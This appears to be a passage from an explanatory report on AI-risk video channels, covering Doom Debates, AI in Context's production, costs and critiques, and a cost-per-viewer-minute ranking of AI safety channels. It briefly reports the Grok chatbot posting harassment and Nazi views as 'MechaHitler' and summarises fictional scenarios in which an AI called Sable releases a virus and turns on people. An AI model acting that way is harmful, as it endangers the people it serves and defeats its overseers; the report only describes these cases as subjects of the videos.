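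Shapira invited two of the accusers onto the show and published the debates on consecutive days. The first was with Steven Balik, an investor who bets against companies, and the second, *Did Eliezer Yudkowsky Really Call for VIOLENCE?*, was with John Alioto, an engineer who has worked at Microsoft and Google. Alioto relied mainly on the March 2023 TIME article in which Yudkowsky wrote that governments should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. Alioto called this violent rhetoric that had helped to create the present moment. Judging by the episode's chapter list, he would have preferred a phrase like "strong deterrent", and the two also argued about how an AI treaty should treat countries that had not signed it.

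In his notes for *Doom Debates!*, Shapira replies that people who fear extinction do act as if it were urgent, but that neither he nor the movement's leaders call for lawless violence. They do accept force as a last resort against someone who flagrantly breaks an agreed policy. He considers this normal for any proposal that governments intend to enforce, and says that nobody has to get hurt if everyone follows the treaty.

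He is right about what the article proposes. Having governments enforce a treaty with airstrikes is a frightening idea, but proposing it no more invites people to attack an executive's house than supporting the police invites them to form a mob. Countries outside the treaty are a harder case, because a state that never agreed to the treaty may regard an airstrike to enforce it as an act of war.

But Alioto also made a claim about cause and effect, which Shapira's reply doesn't settle. A writer can consistently reject violence and still persuade an unstable reader that it is necessary. Whether that happened here depends on what the accused read, how he interpreted it and how ill he was, so blaming a particular article is guesswork.

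Even proof of some influence wouldn't settle what advocates should do. If the risk is anywhere near Shapira's 50 percent, keeping quiet would be hard to justify as a way to save lives. If it is tiny, the warnings frighten people needlessly, and any harm they do is harder to excuse. The disagreement over language is therefore partly a disagreement about the size of the risk.

Someone who accepts the high estimate still has good reason to reject violence. One executive's death would not stop the other companies, and an attack makes it harder to win the public support a treaty would need.

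Advocates can state that reasoning openly and give frightened people something lawful to do. Shapira has been weaker at suggesting what people can do. In February he urged other video makers to say outright that the risk is "insanely high". When one of them asked what he wanted viewers to do, he mentioned writing to Congress, protesting and talking to friends. He admitted that he didn't know which action mattered most, and thought sharing the show was among the best.

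A milder version of the dispute, about misery rather than violence, had come up on *Rationalist Podcasts Unite!*. Eneasz Brodski, one of the other podcast's hosts, had seen people become convinced of doom and then find it harder to live their lives. Shapira asked whether he would make 95 percent of the world's people 95 percent sure of doom if he could do it by snapping his fingers. Brodski said he might not, although he takes the risk seriously.

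## AI in Context: documentary videos made by a staffed team

Shapira made Doom Debates alone for its first year. AI in Context has had salaried staff from the start, and the charity behind it had 50 employees by early 2026, according to 80,000 Hours' *Half-year update* (2026). Chana Messinger runs the video programme and Aric Floyd, a former actor, presents the videos. Phoebe Brooks, who has a film background, produced and edited the first video.

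80,000 Hours had already experimented with videos about AI risk and biological weapons. The team wanted to open the new channel with a story. Chana and Aric wrote at the launch that a good story would give a wide audience a reason to watch, even if viewers didn't know or trust the people who made it. They thought a video on why AI might threaten everyone's existence might need trust they hadn't yet earned. So they began with AI 2027, and hoped viewers would come away thinking that superintelligence is plausible, may arrive soon and is not on track to go well.

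The second long video, "If you remember one AI disaster, make it this one", came out about three months later. It is about Grok, Elon Musk's chatbot, which had been a fairly neutral commentator on Twitter. According to the team's launch post, *The day Elon Musk’s AI became a Nazi*, Grok suddenly began posting sexual harassment and Nazi opinions in 2025 and calling itself MechaHitler.

### From idea to launch

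Messinger (2025) says in *Retrospective and Learnings from AI in Context’s First Two Videos* that the first video took about nine weeks to produce and the second eleven. Her outline of a typical cycle is thirteen weeks long, including up to two weeks of rest after the previous launch.

The team then chooses a subject. It keeps a running document of dozens of topics, along with papers and odd facts it hopes to use, and looks for stories that can help explain technical points. Before choosing, it drafts titles, openings and main scenes for the best candidates and lists the arguments for and against each. The AI 2027 video needed very little of this work because other people had already written the story. This stage took one to three weeks for the MechaHitler video.

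Scripting takes another three or four weeks, and Messinger calls it the biggest obstacle to making more videos. A script needs solid research, a strong opening and a storyline that includes technical explanations. Colleagues, outside volunteers and technical advisers comment on drafts. The team was still rewriting the scripts for its first two videos at the last minute, so it had to reshoot scenes or record extra voice-over.

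The team is hiring writers, though money may not solve the whole problem. Messinger thinks the videos work partly because Floyd knows the subject deeply and has formed his own views, which a hired writer can't do for him.

The main shoot lasts two or three days. The team rents a studio, hires a director of photography, a lighting chief, a sound operator and assistants, and films on professional cinema cameras. Floyd interviews experts separately, often by video call. The cinematic look was partly an accident, since the team had expected to make something closer to the explainers of the news site Vox.

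Editing takes up most of the four and a half weeks between the end of the shoot and the launch. One round of revision can bring more than 200 comments, from a complaint that a cut feels too fast to a proposal to reshoot a section. The editors maintain three versions at once, one each for colleagues, graphics artists and outside reviewers. Meanwhile, other staff write a newsletter, build a web page for viewers who want to know more and make shorter versions for other platforms.

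The team prefers to launch on a Wednesday because work on the video continues for days afterwards. Much of that work goes into the thumbnail, the still image that represents a video in YouTube's listings. The team makes dozens for each video, and *How AI in Context approaches thumbnails* estimates that at least two of the channel's three winning designs were made after launch day.

YouTube lets a channel show different thumbnails to different viewers and compare the results. The team runs each test for about six hours, because the results often shift between the third and sixth hours before settling. The designers then make more thumbnails like the one that did well, or try something less similar if none did. They usually change the title at a different time so they can tell which change made the difference. Big text works well, and the team was surprised to find that graphs do too.

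These tests are the closest the programme comes to a controlled experiment, but they only compare ways of getting people to watch and can't show what anyone learned. The winning designs were probably also partly lucky, because the best of several dozen designs in short tests will tend to look better than it is.

### What the first two videos cost

Messinger published these figures in December 2025. The last row divides total cost by watch hours.

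| | AI 2027 video | MechaHitler video |
|---|---|---|
| Direct costs | about $50,000 | about $64,000 |
| Staff time | about 450 hours | about 450 hours (assumed) |
| Total cost | about $160,000 | about $174,000 |
| Views | 8.9 million | 2.7 million |
| Watch hours | 1.4 million | 419,000 |
| Watch percentage | 29% | 35% |
| Cost per watch hour | $0.11 | $0.42 |

Messinger gives $0.39 for the second video. The small difference may come from a slightly lower total or a later count of hours. The second shoot cost more because Bay Area crews and studios charge more, the team had to travel, and it spent more on props, some of which Messinger considers unnecessary.

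Staff time makes up about two-thirds of each total, at an implied rate of roughly $244 an hour, which must include much more than wages. The number of hours looks low, though. Over nine weeks, 450 hours is 50 a week, little more than one full-time job, for a team that was rewriting its script up to the last minute. Freelancers explain part of this, since their fees presumably count as direct costs. Messinger also assumed that the second video had taken her colleagues as long as the first, without asking them again. If the first video actually took 900 hours, its total would rise to about $270,000 and its cost per watch hour to $0.19, which is still low.

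An earlier total for the first video was $126,000, or nine cents an hour. Studio and crew bills can't have grown much after the release, so the extra $34,000 in the later total probably comes from pricing staff time differently.

The cost per hour also falls as long as people keep watching. Messinger wrote in December that views of both videos had "very much tailed off", but the first gained more than a million views over the next eleven weeks. By 10 March 2026, it had passed 10 million views and the second had passed 3 million, according to Messinger and Floyd (2026), in *New Video*.

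### Why the first video did so well

The team had expected 15,000 to 50,000 views. A commenter on the launch post counted 178,000 on the third day.

Messinger gives more than a dozen reasons for the video's success, including Brooks's professional look, Floyd's charm, the strong opening and the emotional ending. She calls the constant changes to titles and thumbnails crucial. She also thinks the subject was probably a major factor. A BBC World Service video on AI 2027 did unusually well for the BBC, and one by the YouTuber Mithuna Yoganathan did 8.1 times as well as her average video.

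Of the proposed reasons for success, the subject, AI 2027, has the best evidence, because three teams with different styles all got unusually good results from it. That evidence is still weak, since nobody collects examples of AI 2027 videos that flopped. The other reasons come from people looking back at one successful video and picking out what was good about it. With two videos and a dozen possible causes, it is impossible to tell which causes mattered.

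80,000 Hours also announced the video in a newsletter that goes to 500,000 people, and independent channels have nothing like it. If one recipient in twenty had watched, that would have been 25,000 views, well within the range the team expected for the whole video. But the newsletter can't directly account for most of the 8.9 million views, because one view from every recipient would have been less than 6 percent of the total.

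Sharing also explains little of the gap in views between the two videos. Messinger suggests that people shared the first video more, because 4 percent of its traffic came from outside YouTube, compared with 1.1 percent for the second. Those percentages equal roughly 356,000 and 30,000 views, a difference that accounts for only about a twentieth of the gap.

The rest must have come mainly from YouTube itself. Newsletter readers and group chats may still have helped by giving its recommendation system some early viewers to learn from. The share of people who clicked on the video when YouTube offered it rose over time, so the strangers YouTube found seem to have been keener than the first audience. Hank Green, a famous YouTuber, told his followers to watch the MechaHitler video twice, but Messinger could see no clear effect on its views.

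### One hit and the average

The two videos average 5.8 million views, but neither got close to that number. The average fairly summarizes what the money bought but is a poor guide to how many views the next $170,000 will buy.

The first video cost eleven cents per watch hour because it received about 180 times the 50,000 views at the top of the team's forecast. With 50,000 views and the same watch time per view, it would have cost about $20 per watch hour. With 15,000 views, it would have cost about $68.

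Suppose the channel makes eight more videos at $170,000 each, and each gets 300,000 views of the same length. Those eight would cost about $3.60 per watch hour, but the whole programme would still average $0.77 because the first two videos would account for more than four-fifths of the hours. A donor who looked only at the average would expect nearly five times as much watch time per dollar as most of the videos delivered.

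*Early work on "GiveWell for AI Safety"* (also titled *How cost-effective are AI safety YouTubers?*) compared channels in September 2025, when AI in Context had published one long video and a trailer. Its ranking therefore depended on that single hit. Messinger agreed at the time that nobody could predict the channel's future from it. She expected "a lot of regression to the mean", the tendency of an extreme result to be followed by a more ordinary one.

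The second video got less than a third of the first one's views but still passed a million, which Messinger takes as proof that the first was no fluke. Its success is good evidence that the team can make popular videos, but it is not quite an independent test, because the second video started with the nearly 200,000 subscribers the first had brought in. Even after the second video launched, more people watched the first one on most days.

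Two videos are too few to show how often the channel will have another hit, so anyone funding it has to guess. If one video in five reaches several million views, the programme is very cheap however badly the other four do.

### What is an hour of watching worth?

Messinger estimates that an hour spent watching a video is worth between a third and a three-hundredth of an hour spent reading the 80,000 Hours website. This range comes from three differences between viewers and readers. Viewers are much less likely than readers to be people the charity wants to reach, and they probably pay less attention. But most of them would never have found 80,000 Hours otherwise, so the video deserves more of the credit for whatever they learn.

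She doesn't put numbers on the three factors, but invented ones show how they combine. If a viewer is a tenth as likely as a reader to be in the target audience, learns a fifth as much in an hour, and is twice as likely to be someone the charity would otherwise have missed, an hour of video is worth 1/10 × 1/5 × 2, or 1/25, of an hour of reading. If the first number is a hundredth instead, it is worth 1/250.

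Dividing the cost of a watch hour by its relative value gives the cost of producing as much good as one hour of reading:

| Value of a video hour | AI 2027 video | MechaHitler video |
|---|---|---|
| 1/3 of a reading hour | $0.34 | $1.25 |
| 1/30 | $3.40 | $12.50 |
| 1/300 | $34 | $125 |

In 2024 the whole charity spent about $10.4 million, and people spent about 579,000 hours with its content, or about $18 per hour. This benchmark is rough because the spending also paid for services such as individual career advice, and not all of the hours were spent reading. By this measure, the first video is better value than the charity's usual work if an hour of watching it is worth more than about 1/160 of an hour of reading. For the second video, the threshold is about 1/43.

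Messinger says that even at 1/300 the cost is towards the lower end of what 80,000 Hours accepts for its other programmes, but she doesn't list those programmes' costs. The claim may well be true of the first video, since an hour of personal advice could easily cost more than $34. It is harder to believe of the second, at $125.

The range matters even more to how the charity sees itself. Counted one for one, the first video's viewing hours were more than twice the hours of engagement with everything 80,000 Hours offered in 2024. Weighted at 1/300, they added less than 1 percent to that total. The charity's choice between these figures would determine whether it moved most of its staff into video or treated the channel as a sideline.

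### Missing caveats and a missing argument

The sharpest criticism of the first video is about its source, AI 2027, which is a story but presents itself as a forecast, backed by five research appendices and a computer model. Its writers claimed only that 2027 was a plausible year, and none of them thought it was the middle of the range of likely dates.

One critic on the Effective Altruism Forum argued that viewers most needed to know that this forecast depends heavily on its authors' guesses, and that the video left this out. The critic's point was that anyone who doesn't share those guesses has little reason to accept the conclusions. Other critics claim that the model would give much the same dates whatever data went into it. The forecast also relies on a graph by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, which tracks the length of tasks AI can complete, measured by how long they take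 people. The researchers Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis called it misguided to predict AI's future abilities from this graph.

The same critic thought the video implied that most experts agree with AI 2027. In a 2025 survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, 76 percent of respondents thought it unlikely or very unlikely that scaling up current approaches would produce AGI. In a late 2023 survey, researchers' median dates for AGI were 20 to 90 years later than the scenario's. AI has improved quickly since both surveys, and the answers might be different now. But the surveys were the best available evidence of expert opinion when the video came out, and a half-hour video could have included a sentence about them.

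The missing caveats could also hurt the channel later. Some viewers may remember only the year, and if 2027 passes without a catastrophe, some will conclude that the whole worry was unfounded. The channel would have a much better answer for them if the narrator had said plainly that the date was a guess.

Matt Reardon had a different complaint, mostly that the video gave no argument. In a story, the AI turns on people because the writers decided it would. A viewer who thinks engineers would notice and fix the problem sees them fail once in fiction but learns little about why they would fail in reality. Reardon thought the MechaHitler video did better.

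These objections bear on the team's reason for starting with a story. A commenter on Chana and Aric's launch post had the opposite intuition, that specific predictions require more trust than a general argument with its assumptions laid out. Both views seem partly right, because people need very little trust to start watching a story but a good deal to accept it as a forecast.

Of the viewers who rated the first video, 97.3 percent liked it, and two people in an online group for AI safety workers said it was the one thing they would recommend to a friend. Messinger found complaints that included "too speculative" and, for both videos, fear-mongering. One forum user showed the first video to acquaintances and reported that they dismissed the channel as more AI hype and doom. Unlike the people who left ratings, these acquaintances hadn't chosen to watch, so they may be closer to the general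 public, but they are far too few to prove anything.

### The whole argument, in March 2026

The third long video came out on 10 March 2026. Messinger and Floyd felt that the first two had addressed their central message only indirectly, and they wanted to present at least one complete argument that people could lose control of AI and die as a result. They took the argument from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book by Yudkowsky and his MIRI colleague Nate Soares, and gave the video the same title.

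They again used a story, adapted from the book's tale of an AI called Sable, but this time they combined it with the reasoning and current research. Floyd interviewed Soares for five hours. He also spoke to people with a range of opinions about the book, including the congressman Bill Foster, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and Dean Ball, who has also appeared on Doom Debates. In the video, the team says where it agrees and disagrees with Soares and Yudkowsky.

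This largely answers Reardon, and it shows disagreement on screen, as the critic of the first video had wanted. But the story confused Simon Newstead, who praised the production. He couldn't tell why Sable released a virus, why it stopped when it did or how it dealt with rival systems. Viewers who can't follow an AI's reasons will also miss the argument, which is about why a system with the wrong goals would act against people.

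Jacob Peacock, who has worked on studies of factory-farming documentaries, asked who the video was for and whether the team had tested it on a general audience, which he feared would find it too technical. Messinger and Floyd's announcement thanks two technical advisers but mentions no test audience. Showing a rough cut to thirty people who had never read about AI would cost little compared with the second video's budget, and it would probably have revealed Newstead's problem.

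The video also took a long time, coming out about five months after the second. The team had decided not to publish during the holidays and had attempted something more ambitious. In January, Messinger had said that an average of more than three months per video seemed bad to her, given the chance that dangerous AI is close. But she thinks shorter videos wouldn't necessarily be quicker to make, because a story needs a certain length and most of the effort goes into working out how to tell it.

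To produce scripts faster, Brooks, Floyd and an outside writer planned to work on separate ones during the spring. Brooks now works for the channel full time, and the team has also hired an operations associate and contracted another editor and animator. If the three writers each finish a script every three months, the channel could release a video a month, though it would need more editing.

### What the team wants viewers to do

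The first video links to the 80,000 Hours website for viewers who finish it frightened and want to help. An academic who had co-written a report with OpenAI researchers followed the link in the week of the launch and reached the charity's job board. Three of the top five jobs were at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, the companies the video had shown racing towards disaster. An article on whether to work at such companies was much harder to find.

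Conor, who answered for the 80,000 Hours job board, said that it lists roles at the leading AI companies only if they can meaningfully contribute to safety, and leaves out those that advance AI's abilities. Critics replied that safety work at these companies often helps them sell products, and that it improves their reputation. Whoever is right, newcomers need to hear both sides before applying, and the academic's suggestion of sending people through the article first would have been easy to adopt.

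Other viewers have no use for a job board. One commenter worried that students who would not graduate until after 2027 might feel only dread. For the third video, the team tried harder to make the next steps clear. A new web page sorts people by whether they need more background, more skills or a list of opportunities. A commenter, Daniel Friedrich, pointed out that people who weren't going to work in AI safety would still find little there to help them, such as advice on where to donate or how to meet others who are worried.

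In January 2026, a reader from Animal Charity Evaluators told Messinger that the team couldn't choose the right request to make of viewers until it knew what the videos were for. If the aim was awareness, the reader wrote, the team's existing figures were fine. If it was public discussion, the video could ask people to post their worries in the comments. If it was political pressure, both the request and the content would have to change. Messinger replied that the reader was basically right, and that the team had no final measure of success and didn't know how much impact it was having. She called this the team's biggest open question and hoped for more clarity within a quarter or two.

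The team doesn't know who is watching either. Messinger said in 2025 that it wasn't yet targeting a particular audience because it first wanted to find out whether it could make good videos. That was sensible for a new channel, but after 13 million views the team has shown it can make good videos and could start finding out who watches them.

For a careers charity, even tiny effects could matter. If one in 100,000 of the first video's 8.9 million views led someone to take up useful work on AI risk, that would be 89 people at about $1,800 each. If the rate were one in 100 million, it would probably be nobody. Watch hours would be the same in both cases, so they can't show which is closer to the truth. The charity could start to find out by asking people who apply for its advice which video, if any, they saw first, though some viewers would take years to apply.

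Viewers who will never change careers need something else to do, and the video team has lacked a list of options for them. 80,000 Hours' *Archive* (2026) includes a newsletter article of that kind by Rob Wiblin, a host of the charity's podcast, on seven projects that millions of people can help with.

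## Comparing channels by cost: viewer-minutes per dollar

A donor with $100,000 for videos about AI risk could fund The AI Risk Network for two months, Doom Debates for eight, or about 60 percent of an AI in Context documentary. Abramovitch and Chen made their September 2025 ranking to help with choices like this. Chen co-founded Manifund, where videos on AI safety are among the most popular projects, and Abramovitch helps decide where some of its money goes. They modeled the ranking on GiveWell, a charity evaluator that publishes estimates of how much good a dollar does in global health, along with the spreadsheets behind them.

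Their unit is the quality-adjusted viewer-minute (QAVM), a minute of watching multiplied by judgements of who watched and what they heard:

QAVM per dollar = (views × length × watch percentage × audience × fidelity × alignment) ÷ cost

The first three factors give the total viewing time. Abramovitch used the makers' watch data when they sent any. Otherwise, he collected views and lengths with a script and applied his flat rate of 33 percent.

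The audience factor is 1 for a person picked at random from the world's population. It would be 0 for someone who dies as soon as the video ends and perhaps a billion for an audience of only the US president. Most channels should fall between 1 and 10. Abramovitch and Chen considered basing the factor on income, which would give the average American a 7. They rejected this as too controversial and slightly inaccurate, since they would rather reach a poor computer science student at MIT than a mid-level property developer in Miami.

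Fidelity measures how well a minute of a video gets an important message across, compared with a minute of an average Robert Miles video. A video scores 1/4 if Abramovitch would trade four minutes of it for one minute of a Miles video.

Alignment runs from −1 to 1 and depends on what the funder wants people to hear. A funder who most wants viewers to change careers, and cares half as much about a pause in AI development, would give 0.5 to a video calling for a pause. A video arguing for the opposite of the funder's message would get −1.

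### Who pays for the channels

Rational Animations, which makes animated explainers, is the most expensive channel in the ranking. It told Abramovitch that it had spent $4,395,132, more than all the other channels combined. At least $2.785 million came from Open Philanthropy, the foundation now called Coefficient Giving, whose main donor is the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Another $400,000 came from the FTX Future Fund, the charitable arm of a cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed in 2022. Before the channel replied, Abramovitch had estimated its spending by adding up the public grants and allowing 10 percent for anything he had missed. He got about $3.5 million, a fifth less than the channel reported.

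Miles has received much smaller grants. A public donations database shows about $300,000 from the Long-Term Future Fund over three years. Instead of using that figure, Abramovitch assumed that Miles's work had cost $100,000 a year for ten years, or $1 million in total.

Spartz, whose channel Species appears in the ranking as AI Species, said he had spent $100,000 on his videos and about a year of his own time, which he valued at another $100,000. Abramovitch asked makers who were living on savings to put a price on their time. He argued that a channel could otherwise look cheap for as long as its founder went unpaid. This is the right approach for anyone deciding whether to fund such a channel for years, though it lowered the scores of AI Species and Doom Debates.

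Cognitive Revolution, Nathan Labenz's interview podcast, has sponsors. Abramovitch subtracted its income from its costs, since a donor only has to cover what sponsors don't. Over about two years, the show had spent $250,000 on production, paid Labenz about $250,000 and earned $500,000. On those figures, its net cost was zero and its score infinite. Abramovitch avoided this by valuing Labenz's time at $250,000 a year, twice his actual pay, which raised the total cost to $750,000 and the net cost to $250,000.

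The show's place in the ranking therefore depends mostly on how Abramovitch valued Labenz's time. At $150,000 a year, the net cost would have been $50,000 and the score five times higher. Abramovitch admitted that the show "somewhat breaks" his formulas. Subtracting income gives absurd results for a channel that nearly breaks even, though it makes sense for one that earns a little.

Few channels are close to that point. Spartz said YouTube ads bring in roughly $3 to $10 per thousand views of a longer video and sponsors pay five to ten times as much. By his estimate, a video with a million views could earn $30,000 to $70,000 from a sponsor, but a channel whose videos get 20,000 views can't support itself that way.

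### What a dollar bought

Michael Dickens, who commented on the ranking, used the same spreadsheet to calculate views per dollar for each entry. He also published scores that combined views with viewer-minutes. The last column was calculated backwards from those scores, so its figures are approximate. None of the figures include the quality factors.

| Channel | Views per dollar | Viewer-minutes per dollar |
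|---|---|---|
| AI in Context | 36 | 360 |
| AI Species | 35 | 350 |
| Cognitive Revolution | 23 | 250 |
| Future of Life Institute | 35 | 170 |
| The AI Risk Network | 8 | 140 |
| The Inside View (YouTube) | 7 | 60 |
| Robert Miles | 7 | 32 |
| Rational Animations | 5 | 30 |
| Doom Debates | 1 | 20 |
| The Inside View (TikTok) | 217 | 18 |

The AI in Context figure rests on its one hit.

Abramovitch concluded that the best value came from makers who earn money from their work and from well-produced videos of 5 to 30 minutes. Long podcasts and short clips did worse. But Cognitive Revolution, a podcast with long interviews, came near the top. When readers pressed him, he called his view on length "a very weak claim" based on too few channels.

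He also wrote that good channels produce 150 to 300 QAVMs per dollar, "or about 2.5–5 hours". That range fits the table's raw minutes better than the adjusted ones. Miles's adjusted score is about 380, and Cognitive Revolution's would be around 600 with the weights Abramovitch seems to have given it. QAVMs also can't be converted into hours, because one minute watched by someone with an audience factor of 12 counts as 12 QAVMs.

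### Robert Miles at 32, 380 or 5,700

Miles's channel is an example of how much the weights and the data can each change a result. Abramovitch estimated that viewers had watched the channel for 31.6 million minutes. Dividing that by a cost of $1 million gives about 32 minutes per dollar, well below the middle of the table. But Abramovitch gave Miles's audience a weight of 12, which alone raises the score to about 380.

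The 12 came from an informal survey. Over three days, Abramovitch asked about fifty people which AI safety YouTubers they watched, varying the wording. Nearly all were at Mox, an events and working space in San Francisco, or at a local social evening. Everyone named Miles first, and three said they worked in AI safety because of him. Abramovitch thought this might justify an even higher number.

The three careers are the best evidence that a channel changed what anyone did. If they were the only ones, they would have cost about $333,000 each, but there are probably many more, since he asked so few people. Everyone named Miles first, but that is weaker evidence. Michaël Trazzi, who hosts The Inside View, pointed out that Miles started years before the others and is one of the few who put their own face on screen, so his name is bound to come up. The survey was also taken in a room full of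 people who already care about AI safety, so it can't show who else was watching.

Miles then replied with better data. His channel had 773,130 watch hours, or 46.4 million minutes. He estimated that his many popular videos for Computerphile added another 97.3 million minutes. He thought he had received about $300,000 in total.

| Viewing time counted | Cost | Minutes per dollar | With audience factor of 12 |
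|---|---|---|---|
| Abramovitch's estimate | $1 million | 32 | 380 |
| Miles's own channel | $1 million | 46 | 560 |
| Own channel and Computerphile | $1 million | 144 | 1,700 |
| Own channel and Computerphile | $300,000 | 479 | 5,700 |

The second row is the fairest comparison with other channels. The last row leaves out the years when Miles funded himself, and the last two rows both leave out whatever Computerphile spent on filming and editing. Miles would look like fifteen times better value to a donor who saw only the last row than to one who saw only the first.

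### Is it better than buying advertising?

Abramovitch and Chen compared the channels with two kinds of advertising. Promoting an existing video on YouTube costs about three cents for a view of roughly 15 seconds, which is 12 cents a minute, or 8.3 minutes per dollar. A 30-second advert during the 2025 Super Bowl cost about $8 million and reached 120 million Americans. They watched for 60 million minutes, or 7.5 minutes per dollar. Paying people the world's average wage of $6 an hour to watch would buy 10 minutes per dollar.

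Every entry in the table beats these figures, though Doom Debates and the TikTok clips only by a factor of about two. The gap looks much bigger if the channels' scores include quality factors and the adverts' don't. Miles is four times as good as the adverts on raw minutes, but his quality-adjusted score of 380 is almost fifty times the Super Bowl's unadjusted 8. Abramovitch suggested tripling the Super Bowl figure because its viewers are mostly American, which would raise it to 24. The income guide that he and Chen discussed would raise it to over 50.

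The benchmarks also leave out the cost of making the advert, and someone who picks a video usually pays more attention than someone watching an advert during a game. The channels' real advantage is therefore probably larger than the difference in raw minutes. But a channel could deliver far more viewer-minutes per dollar than a Super Bowl advert and still have little effect.

### Errors in the data

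Trazzi found the most serious mistakes. Abramovitch had asked him for his TikTok viewing time, received views instead, and estimated the minutes from those, getting about a tenth of the true figure. They also disagreed about costs. Trazzi counted the four weeks he had worked under a grant from Manifund, at $2,000 a week. Abramovitch counted all thirteen weeks since the first clip, including the unpaid ones, which came to $26,000. Even at the higher cost, the correct viewing time of 4.15 million minutes gives 160 minutes per dollar instead of 18, which would move the clips from last place to fifth.

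The ranking also overstated views for the podcast of the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of powerful AI. It listed the podcast at a cost of $500,000 but credited it with 17 million views, the total for FLI's whole YouTube channel. About 12 million of those came from three films on autonomous weapons and nuclear war. Trazzi counted roughly 1 million views for the podcast itself. If an episode lasts 90 minutes and people watch 12 percent of it, as they did with his own most viewed podcasts, a million views come to 10.8 million minutes, or about 22 per dollar, compared with 170 in the table. Abramovitch confirmed that he had used views for the whole channel and said the figure had "a wide error bar".

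The flat 33 percent also makes bought views look much better than they are. Suppose a channel buys nearly all the views of an hour-long podcast at three cents each and supplies no watch data. The formula counts 20 minutes per view, so the channel scores about 670 minutes per dollar, higher than anything in the table. If the viewers left after 15 seconds, the true figure is about 8. Abramovitch's defence is that the formula already includes the cost of the adverts, but that holds only if the viewing time has been measured. The ranking didn't clearly mark which channels had sent real data, which he promised to fix.

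Trazzi had seen a draft and asked for a delay so he could help fix it. Chen answered that waiting for everyone's feedback would slow the project too much, since he and Abramovitch together had only about a quarter of a full-time job to spend on it. They preferred to publish early and take corrections in public. That quickly brought out better data, including Miles's, but anyone who read the ranking only on the first day saw the wrong numbers.

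### Whose weights?

Abramovitch gave Trazzi's TikTok clips an overall quality score of 0.1 and his YouTube videos 0.2, compared with 12 for Miles. Trazzi objected that his second most watched video was an interview with Miles, so it could hardly be sixty times worse than Miles's own work. He then scored his TikTok clips at 1.0 and his YouTube videos at 2.7.

Correcting the viewing time and changing the quality score from 0.1 to 1.0 raises the estimate for the same clips from 1.8 QAVMs per dollar (18 minutes × 0.1) to 160 (160 minutes × 1.0).

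Neither man was well placed to settle the matter. Trazzi was scoring his own work, and he halved one of his scores after another reader, Neel Nanda, doubted that people scrolling through TikTok take in that much. Abramovitch had earlier publicly criticised Trazzi's grant as an example of wasteful spending, though he said this had not affected the weights. He answered all such complaints by suggesting that readers copy the spreadsheet and enter their own numbers. That helps donors who already have firm opinions, but everyone else still has to rely on Abramovitch's. If ten people with no stake in any channel had separately scored a sample of videos, the spread of their scores would have shown how much the weights can be trusted.

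Spartz proposed using advertising rates as a more objective measure, because advertisers pay more to reach people who act on what they see. He said that views of short clips earn ten to a hundred times less than views of longer videos. But advertisers want buyers, so a well-paid fund manager may be worth a lot to them and very little to someone trying to recruit safety researchers.

Choosing which channels to include also took judgement. Abramovitch left out Dwarkesh Patel, whose audience is known to be influential, because few of his interviews are about AI safety and nobody in the survey named him. Chen wanted him included. One reader pointed out that the weights were meant for such cases, since a low alignment factor could have accounted for the off-topic episodes.

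### The first minute and the hundredth

Dickens thought the formula favoured long videos because it counts every minute a person watches equally. He argued that the hundredth minute probably matters far less than the first. The TikTok clips rank last by viewer-minutes per dollar but first, by a wide margin, by views per dollar.

Another reader preferred 100 million people watching a two-minute introduction to 4 million watching for an hour. Abramovitch wasn't sure, but said he would prefer the hour if 5 or 6 million people watched it. This implies that he values an hour at about 17 to 20 two-minute views. The formula values it at 30, so by his own judgement it somewhat overvalues long videos. If value grew with the logarithm of the minutes watched, as Dickens suggested, an hour could be worth fewer than four two-minute views. We can't tell from published figures who is right, because nobody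 outside YouTube knows how many minutes each person watched across all these channels.

Abramovitch replied by asking when anyone had last acted because of a video shorter than a minute. Most people would struggle to name a case. But as one commenter argued, a clip can also work indirectly, by making the idea familiar and leading the platform to recommend more videos about it. The longer video that persuades the viewer would then get all the credit.

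Spartz's own income gives some support to Dickens. His longest video, at 40 minutes, earned about $7 per thousand views, and his shortest, at 10 minutes, earned about $4. The longer one was four times the length but brought in less than twice the money. (This may only reflect how often YouTube inserts adverts.)

### A short film on a small budget

Writing Doom, a 27-minute film by Suzy Shepherd, was missing from the original list. Its characters are television writers who have to come up with a plot about superintelligence. It won the $20,000 grand prize in a contest run by FLI and had about 507,000 views when a reader suggested adding it. If viewers watched a third of it on average, they watched 4.56 million minutes in total, or 228 minutes per dollar of prize money.

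The prize isn't the film's cost, however, which Trazzi believed was less than $20,000 and perhaps less than $10,000, without counting Shepherd's time. At $10,000, the film would score 456 and beat every channel in the table. If she also put in half a year of work worth $50,000, the total would be $60,000 and the score would fall to 76. Counting her time is closer to how Abramovitch treated other makers, and a score of 76 is still more than twice that of Rational Animations.

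Trazzi thought the film deserved extra credit because Shepherd wrote an original story. He argued that people who watch AI safety videos tend to follow several channels, so someone who has seen four videos about AI 2027 will get little from a fifth. This seems right for regular viewers, but it matters much less for AI in Context's first video, which probably reached millions of people who had never heard of the scenario.

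Abramovitch added the film to the unweighted part of the spreadsheet within days. He planned to cover podcasts, books, articles and open letters next, then compare all of these with research and lobbying. A later copy of Abramovitch and Chen's post has the same figures in its text as the original.

### Past averages and the next dollar

A donor needs to know what the next dollar will buy, but Abramovitch acknowledged that he had measured the average for money already spent. For example, Cognitive Revolution came third in the table, but it already covers its costs, so a donation might buy no extra episodes. A lower-ranked channel about to lose its only editor could make much better use of the money.

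Shapira complained that the ranking compared the early investment in his show with the mature years of others. Abramovitch refused to count future growth because every maker would argue that their channel was about to grow quickly. He was right not to rely on makers' forecasts, but Dickens had suggested projecting each channel's growth from its past views instead, and putting less trust in channels with only a few videos.

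The list also leaves out channels that failed. Suppose that for every new channel that gets 150 viewer-minutes per dollar, three others spend the same amount and reach nobody. A donor funding new channels has to pay for the failures too, and would get about 38 viewer-minutes per dollar across all four.

The most fundamental objection is that a viewer-minute has no value in itself. One reader compared it to counting bed nets handed out instead of malaria cases prevented. Abramovitch agreed that he really wanted viewers to think, change careers, protest and write to governments, and he used minutes because he could count them. Trazzi proposed multiplying views by the share of viewers who do what the video asks. That share was at least 2.5 percent for one small channel. He conceded that this method would undervalue videos that start someone on a career change lasting years.

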